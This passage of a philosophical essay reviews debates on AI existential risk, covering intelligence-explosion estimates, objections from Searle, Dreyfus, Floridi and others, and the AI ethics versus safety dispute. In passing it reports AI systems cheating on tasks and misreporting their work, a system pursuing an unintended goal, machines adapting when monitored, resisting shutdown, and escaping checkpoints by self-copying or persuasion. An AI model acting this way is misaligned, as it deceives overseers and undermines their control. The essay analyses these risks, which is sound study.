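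Chan and colleagues list obstacles to an intelligence explosion much like Thorstad's. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress, though systems can learn mathematics and programming from their own checked attempts. Experiments also need computing power, and nobody yet knows whether they need proportionally more of it as models get larger. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion.

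The severity of a bottleneck also depends on whether researchers can work around it. Thorstad's example, in which speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster, assumes they can't. Tadepalli gives a formula for cases where extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little work on others. By Tadepalli's estimate of how far this is possible, automating nine-tenths of research tasks would allow up to about 370 times as much research. This is still a limit, and an explosion would require AI to keep taking over more of the remaining tenth.

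*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) gives a different answer to Thorstad's demand for strong evidence. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse think an explosion is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade, but their case for preparing doesn't require certainty. They argue that little would be lost by doing much of the preparation if no explosion came, and that anyone who waits for proof will be too late. Their abstract describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years, with dangers that include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. If "a few years" means five, that is a twentyfold speed-up. Progress could accelerate that much and then level off without machines ever becoming thousands of times more intelligent than people.

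Thorstad also considers what people should do now. For example, someone who expects a singularity soon has more reason to pay for brain preservation in the hope of later uploading. He adds that without an explosion, philosophers who predict extinction need further arguments. But his argument doesn't show that a twentyfold speed-up would be safe, or that it is unlikely.

### What the laboratories report

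When Thorstad wrote, there was little direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. There is more now, but most of it comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues, who cite both figures, say that AI systems still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some research debugging that experienced people can do.

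Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If writing code was never the slowest part of the work, automating most of it could leave the overall pace nearly unchanged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times. Both estimates are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

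### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. In 1965, Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, an explosion might not follow, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could weaken the feedback from one generation to the next. The models give the same three cases as the growth equation, with their measure of total feedback in place of r.

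Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the feedback is, using an index that combines many tests of AI ability. With current data, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Even if the fourfold productivity gain is accurate and all of it came in that period, it amounts to about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that progress is not currently sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is probably getting stronger.

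Their 15 per cent threshold assumes that software becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. They also mention an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The average could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, the feedback over those nine would be right at the original threshold. The result is therefore evidence against an explosion already being under way, but not strong evidence.

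Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than broadly in the near term. AI might quickly get better at improving software, where it can check its results, and much more slowly at anything that requires judgement or experiments in the physical world. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the research until another part limits progress. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient.

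Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, published a newer estimate in late October 2026. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI systems to become able to do more kinds of research task and to get more done on each chip, with returns above 1 on both. If they only became more efficient, the tasks that still need people would limit progress, and if they only took on more tasks, each task would get a smaller share of a fixed supply of chips. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for each extends well below 1.

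In simulations that drew at random from these ranges, an explosion occurred 49 per cent of the time. This is not the probability that one will happen, because the model omits the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's view that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, unless limits on computing power are severe or the growth stops early.

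### What would settle it

The speed of AI progress isn't enough to determine whether intelligence will explode. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, and feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work gets done. It proposes asking whether AI systems help to build successors that need less effort to achieve the next gain of similar size, and whether this keeps happening over several generations.

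It would probably be most useful to measure how fast the leading companies' software is becoming more efficient and how much research that takes. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for everything else in the model combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

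Outsiders mostly can't make this measurement. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead would cost less.

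Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example of Turing would apply even to a good measurement, because a single measurement covers only part of the curve. Returns above 1 this year could fall below 1 after a few more generations, once the easier improvements had been made. To test Thorstad's view properly, companies would have to repeat the measurement for each new generation of AI systems and publish whether returns were falling.

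## The case that machines lack the minds the argument needs

Thorstad disputes only how fast machines would improve. Other philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument, because they think computers lack the kind of mind that could threaten anyone. Some of them mean that machines will never be conscious, and others that machines will never be able to do what people do. Only a lack of ability would clearly keep us safe, because a machine that felt nothing might still be very good at designing weapons.

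### Searle and the Chinese room

In 2014 the American philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books* and concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us "all by themselves" were not a real danger. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the main steps of his argument. Searle says that for us to worry about a malicious machine, its malice has to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness. In his view, computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and we only design them to behave as if they did.

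This relies on an argument Searle had been making since 1980, when he published *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was arguing against the claim that a program which answered questions about short stories literally understood them. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook, in English, for matching Chinese characters with others. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes back sensible answers without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics reply that he is only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and still know no Chinese.

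Even if the argument is sound, it shows less than people often suppose. In an exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle said he had claimed only that running a program does not by itself guarantee a mind. He denied having shown that a computer can't be conscious, or that only neurons can produce a mind. In his view, a machine would also need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. His 2014 review compares such a machine to an artificial heart, which pumps blood without any muscle, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. Searle admits that nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry an artificial brain would have to copy.

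To conclude that computers have no motives at all, Searle adds that computation exists only relative to an observer. When a pocket calculator adds two and two, electrical changes occur in it, and we interpret them as addition. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes this passage, calls it something like a quibble over words, since it would hardly matter what we called a machine's activity if the machine were arguing the point with us. Searle could instead say that computers are made of the wrong material, but in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that people who take this view often don't specify which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters.

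### The reply that behaviour is enough

Bostrom never assumed that a computer would be conscious, so his argument survives even if Searle is right that none ever will be. According to MIRI, Bostrom's book describes its definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal" about consciousness. A footnote adds that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage. Chalmers had set aside the same objection in 2010 by stipulating that intelligence means producing the right physical outputs. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard says that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI is in what it does.

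Searle anticipated this reply. He agreed that behaviour is all we need from a computer that flies planes or wins at chess, but made an exception for malice. The exception doesn't help him, because Bostrom's paperclip maximizer isn't malicious. MIRI gives a small real example of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading programs made millions of automated trades and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

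Searle also says it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He therefore accepts that unconscious machines could carry out the killing, but he denies that they could set out to do it on their own.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks this remaining claim in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He starts from Searle's admission that a computer might in principle duplicate all of a person's outward behaviour. The duplicate would contain something that functioned as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire" (the z is for zombie). People form new desires, including terrible ones, so the duplicate would form new z-desires. Chess programs already do something similar. A program that tunes itself by playing against itself may come to favour certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer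 told it to. Having only a z-desire to win does not make the program easier to beat.

This seems to me — or rather to anyone who accepts Searle's admission — hard to answer.

The system Bales and colleagues describe, which kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, likewise pursued an aim nobody had given it. If a much more capable machine learned a harmful aim in the same way, Searle could say it had no real motive, but that would be no reason to expect it to act differently.

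### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus denied that machines would ever produce the behaviour, so the reply that behaviour is enough doesn't work against him. He argued that people mostly don't act by following rules. A good driver sees what to do because she has a body, long practice and things she cares about, and she could not write down most of this know-how. The AI programs of the time consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written down, so Dreyfus expected them to fail at much of what people find easy. If no machine can acquire such skill, Chalmers's first premise is false.

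Chalmers answers Dreyfus much as he does Penrose. Dreyfus's argument is about machines that manipulate symbols according to rules, so engineers could build another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. This reply looks better now than in 2010, because the neural networks behind current AI learn their skills from examples, without anyone writing those skills down as rules. Their success suggests that Dreyfus was largely right about the older programs' flaws, but it also shows that his criticism doesn't apply to every machine.

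A defender of Dreyfus could say that these networks still have no bodies or needs, and will therefore be bad at judging what matters in an unfamiliar situation. The debugging failures that Chan and colleagues report give this some support. But Anthropic says that AI now writes most of its code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled work in general requires a body. People also exercise the abilities that worry Carlsmith, such as science, strategy and persuasion, largely through words and screens, so a machine could have them even if it were very bad at physical tasks like folding laundry.

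### Floridi's two churches

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, wrote the other book that Searle reviewed in 2014. He is as dismissive of superintelligence as Searle, but for partly different reasons. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he argues that both sides of the debate are mistaken. He calls one side the "Church of Singularitarians", whose members believe in Good's intelligence explosion, and the other the "Church of AItheists", whose members don't believe in true AI, meaning machines like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

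Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible" rather than impossible, because we have no idea how to begin engineering it and understand very little about our own brains. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he agrees with the physicist Stephen Hawking that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

Our ignorance of the brain is a weaker reason than it sounds. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything, and engineers now train networks whose workings they only partly understand. Floridi's own account of AI causes him a bigger problem. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he describes AI as successful agency without intelligence. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he explains that ordinary devices, though "no cleverer than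 a toaster", outperform us at more and more tasks, largely because we have adapted the world to them. He says we should ask what our surroundings are gradually enabling such devices to achieve.

That is close to the reply that behaviour is enough. If machines can act successfully without understanding anything, their lack of understanding doesn't protect us. Our protection, on this account, is that they succeed only in surroundings that suit them, and Floridi thinks people keep creating more of these. Software, financial markets and online conversation already suit machines very well. Floridi can reply that people still decide what to hand over to machines, and he calls for foresight in designing the digital world. But then safety depends on human choices, as Bostrom also thinks.

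### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make a much stronger claim. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

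William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, says in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Even a practical obstacle could keep us safe for a long time, so it matters more whether engineers need to model the brain at all.

A machine might behave as intelligently as a person without predicting what any actual person would do. Weather models can produce realistic weather, even though forecasters can't work out whether it will rain in a particular town three months from now. A machine might also become intelligent without modeling the human nervous system. Playing chess is a capability of that system, but the engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't model it. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that general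 intelligence, unlike chess, can't be achieved without such a model.

The abilities of AI systems in 2026 make this view harder to believe but don't disprove it. Chatbots already perform well in short versions of Turing's test, and Anthropic says it leaves part of its research to AI under only high-level supervision. These systems don't match people in everything, but they have acquired a wide range of human abilities without a model of the brain, and each new ability makes it less likely that such a model is necessary. The systems that worry Carlsmith need to surpass people only at some tasks, so they could exist even if Landgrebe and Smith were right that no machine will ever match people at everything.

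### Whether consciousness helps to predict behaviour

Justin Smith-Ruiu, a philosopher and historian of philosophy, argues that it "matters predictively" whether a machine is conscious and whether it wants anything. He makes the argument in The Hinternet, in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. Smith-Ruiu objects that much of their case makes sense only if machines become conscious. He also accuses the more fervent believers in AI of something close to a "motte-and-bailey retreat", which means making a bold claim and then falling back on a modest one under pressure. He thinks they used to predict machines with malign intentions, and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all.

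The charge doesn't fit the history of the philosophers' views very well. Bostrom had already left open in 1998 whether a superintelligence would be conscious, long before the past two years in which Smith-Ruiu noticed the retreat. But Smith-Ruiu's claim about prediction is a better objection than Searle's. He asks whether an unconscious machine would behave dangerously in the first place. Replying that a machine's behaviour could kill us whether or not it was conscious doesn't answer him. Neither does defining intelligence by outputs, because that doesn't settle which outputs a machine will produce.

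His opponents therefore need a reason to think that unconscious machines could plan and pursue aims. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and compare consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs to work but a robot arm doesn't. They call this only their best guess. Chess gives it some support, since anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them without deciding whether it wants to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the point to deception, arguing that an unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell when people were monitoring it and adapt its behaviour. Researchers can test for this ability without a theory of consciousness.

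The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) that a lookup table storing a response to every possible input could act intelligently while having almost no potential for consciousness. If so, no behaviour strictly requires consciousness. But the table would be astronomically large, so we can learn little from it about machines that people could build. Perhaps every practical way of building a flexible planner also makes it conscious. Smith-Ruiu would then be right that consciousness has predictive value, since if we knew a machine was unconscious, we could infer that it couldn't plan flexibly. By the same reasoning, though, if we saw a machine planning flexibly, we should conclude that it was conscious, and we would have no reason to feel safer.

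Hoel thinks that a machine's beliefs about its own consciousness would affect what it did. A machine with good reason to believe it was not conscious would have no selfish moral objection to shutdown and would not conclude that its own welfare outweighed ours. This doesn't quite support Smith-Ruiu, because an unconscious machine that wrongly believed it was conscious might resist just as hard. Even a machine that correctly believed it was unconscious could have other motives to resist. Hoel grants that it could still refuse shutdown for the greater good, and a paperclip maximizer would refuse so that it could make more paperclips.

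Nobody can yet say which machines are conscious. Hoel reports that one recent attempt to combine many theories of consciousness gives probabilities of machine consciousness from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Suppose Smith-Ruiu is right, and that a conscious superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an unconscious one only 1 per cent. Across that range, the overall risk would run from about 1.1 to 8.2 per cent. Consciousness would then matter a great deal for prediction, but our uncertainty about it would be a reason for more concern about the danger.

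## The case that extinction is the wrong risk to put first

A person can accept that an unconscious machine might be dangerous and still think that researchers and governments should deal with other problems first. This view spread quickly in 2023. After hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, quotes the editorial's conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

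The critics have in mind harms such as biased decisions, disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs. People who study these problems usually call their field AI ethics, and people who study how humans might lose control of AI call theirs AI safety.

Much of the criticism appeared in interviews, newspapers and blogs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three of the most popular arguments as premises and conclusions, and judge all three inadequate. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the others hold academic posts.

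### The Distraction Argument

Their first reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, technology executives come to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies frame public discussion around future risks, and politicians write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.
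3. Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. Politicians haven't ignored present harms either. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

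They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they grant there may be some distraction. This seems right, but much of their evidence consists of single examples that critics can read differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in the review *AI going rogue?*, cite the same Californian bill as a sign of how far the extinction narrative has shaped policy. The veto stopped the bill from becoming law, but legislators had already spent time on it.

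Even a sound Distraction Argument would leave open how large the risk is. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this question may matter more. Some distraction from smaller harms would be worth accepting if machines might kill everyone, but there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if the danger is imaginary. He complains that critics in AI ethics rarely explain why they think it is imaginary. Thorstad is an exception, since he has made the Distraction Argument on his blog and also argues at length that there will be no intelligence explosion.

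### Measuring the distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact each would have.

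The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction, as people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not repeat it. There the rating was 0.11 points higher, too little to distinguish from no effect.

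The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers indifferent to other risks. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a legislature or funding body has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

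The evidence about institutions is thinner. Häggström describes a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who tracked various signs of attention to AI ethics after that spring's warnings about extinction and found that attention and resources grew substantially over the rest of the year. But interest in AI of every kind was growing after ChatGPT, so this growth doesn't show whether AI ethics would have gained more without the warnings. If, for example, attention to present harms rose from 100 to 130 but would otherwise have reached 160, the warnings crowded some of it out.

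Concern about extinction does not seem to have displaced worries about other risks among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who each chose from 24 kinds of AI risk the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), the centralization of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent, so even the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been at random. The short period probably favoured nearer-term risks.

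The prospect of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than the critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to mobilise people, so their advice to talk about nearer harms is partly tactical.

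### Human failings and checkpoints

The second popular argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, holds that we can prevent disaster without studying superintelligence. Slightly shortened, it says:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only because of human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance and malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
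3. People have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

They object that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Several research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could count their failure to coordinate as a human failing, but then every technological disaster comes from human failings and the premise no longer helps us decide what to do. They also reject the fourth premise, because we may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. This objection seems decisive. For example, Bostrom's treacherous turn gives testers a reason to distrust a machine's good behaviour, and someone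 who had thought only about careless users might never consider that possibility.

The third argument is about checkpoints:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the failure of attempts to switch it off.
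2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent a superintelligence from threatening humanity's existence.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, made a fuller version of this case in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. The four, three academics in Montreal and a Google vice president, deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Hundreds of millions of years ago, they say, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment.

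Richards and colleagues argue that AI does none of these things on its own. It depends on people for power, chips and repairs, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us. This would change only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without people, and each step towards that would give us a chance to reconsider. They accept some research on extinction but deny that it should be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They say that governments can pass only so many laws and that some laws conflict. For example, limits on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make the industry less transparent and help monopolies.

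Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would not stop an AI so good at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers. Häggström adds that an AI without robots could get people to act for it. The decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but developers may not recognise a dangerous system in time, and competitors may not agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. That was one occasion, and companies might behave differently after a serious accident.

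Their reply is strongest if machines improve quickly. If progress is slow, people may reach several checkpoints while machines are only slightly better planners than humans. But our usefulness to a machine would protect us only until it could replace us, and in the meantime it would have a reason to help automate the economy.

The number of checkpoints may also give false comfort. Suppose people have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the danger at each of five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If a single cause, such as rivalry between governments, determines the outcome at every checkpoint, it gets past all five 50 per cent of the time. Researchers also have to work out in advance what each checkpoint looks like, so the argument is a poor reason to neglect the research.

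### Whose safety

Some academic critics are more concerned with who defines the danger than with how much attention it gets. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms AI should be safe. They argued that a purely technical approach to safety is inadequate and that researchers must also consider the social setting in which people build and use AI systems.

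A machine aligned with its makers may not do what everyone else wants. A surveillance system that perfectly obeys the repressive government that built it is aligned with its makers but endangers the people it watches. Solving the technical problem of control could even make those people's position worse. This objection applies to any programme that treats control of the machine as the whole of safety, even if the risk of extinction is serious.

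Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, ask who speaks for "humanity" in these debates. They say that the main advocates of longtermism, who come from the technology industry and effective altruism, are too alike to represent everyone, and that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about ethics. They also object that longtermism's aim of producing the most good can justify sacrificing people's present rights to prevent a distant disaster, and that it undervalues the family and community ties that many non-Western traditions treat as the starting point of ethics. They want existential risk to receive attention alongside other problems.

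*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the focus on extinction nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. Its example is Kenya, where disinformation was already doing damage before large language models.

The narrow background of the people who warn about extinction is a reason to check which dangers they have overlooked, but it is not evidence that the danger they describe is unreal. The case for concern does not depend on longtermism either, since extinction would also kill the people whom Jecker and colleagues want to protect. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public. He thinks it is a needlessly roundabout way to tell people that they and their families might die, and that it may make the matter seem less urgent.

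### The charge about ideology

In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ambition to build general AI through these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that developers use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

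Torres thinks that people who warn about AI and people who race to build it belong to the same tradition. According to Häggström, Torres predicts that those who warn will join the race as soon as they believe alignment is solved. Häggström finds some support for this in the behaviour of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the statement on extinction and kept developing more powerful systems. But he calls much of the article an exercise in digging up discreditable connections. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton's remark that replacement by machines is a more serious threat than bias, but omitting the end of the sentence, where Hinton says that bias needs urgent attention.

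The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Whether Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence is sound doesn't depend on what its defenders believe about human enhancement. But their history is relevant to whether we should trust them to decide what a good future would be. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

Häggström says his own heart is mostly on the AI safety side, so he is not a neutral judge. He suggests that many AI ethicists dismiss extinction because they see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble making sense of a danger to everyone. He labels this as speculation, but he is still explaining his opponents' belief by their ideology, which is a kind of argument he criticises.

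### Work on genocide and extinction

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk and accuses the field of ignoring existing scholarship. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the Scopus database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The chapter reports that a similar search in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide and 138,280 on extinction.

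These counts don't refute Bostrom's narrower complaint. Many of the papers on extinction are presumably about other species, and the chapter acknowledges that psychologists use the word for something unrelated. A search of another database, JSTOR, found 66,809 results for "human extinction", more than for "genocide", so it probably counted any text that contained both "human" and "extinction".

The complaint about the neglect of work on genocide is stronger. The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Bostrom's definition depends on whether humanity could recover from a disaster, and the history of peoples who survived such events is some of the best evidence about recovery. The chapter also argues that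 genocide permanently removes some ways of being human, and so curtails humanity's potential in something like Bostrom's sense. Bostrom could answer that he means the potential of the whole species. That answer keeps his categories consistent, but it doesn't explain why a philosopher who studies catastrophe should ignore this history.

Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about the neglect of social and material conditions. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none seriously discussed the investment, politics, chips and data that any future AI would depend on. Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only articles in two databases, so it missed books such as *Superintelligence*. More recent work does better on some of these points. Chan and colleagues, for example, discuss training time, data and computing power in detail,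 but they focus mostly on technical limits and say little about politics.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two sets of concerns together by distinguishing two kinds of existential risk from AI. In the decisive kind, a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe through a sudden, large-scale event, as in the paperclip example. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions might build up and weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

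Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to agree on basic facts. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and people have stopped trusting institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and distrust keeps people from cooperating to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments preoccupied with crises at home can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

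A simple model shows how the accumulation works. Suppose society can recover from any shock smaller than 10 on some scale, and the blackout is a shock of 6. Five problems, namely manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, each lower that limit by 1. One problem alone leaves the limit at 9, so society survives the blackout, but all five lower it to 5, and society collapses. Solving any two of the five would raise the limit to 7, enough for society to survive. On this view, work on present harms can prevent an existential catastrophe even if nobody builds a superintelligence. The model adds the problems together, whereas Kasirzadeh expects them to make one another worse.

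To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and connected countries can also help one another. The scenario has the same gap. It ends with wars and the possibility of irreversible collapse, but includes no step that rules out recovery over the following centuries.

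A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and encourages regulators to look for early warnings. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. But researchers would first have to learn where the dangerous thresholds lie, and she leaves that to future work.

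Her distinction gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance, but less reason to care about harms that don't weaken society as a whole. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. A hiring program that unfairly rejects disabled applicants seriously wrongs them even if it makes civilisation no more fragile. People who want governments to act on such harms would still have to argue that fairness to those applicants matters in its own right.

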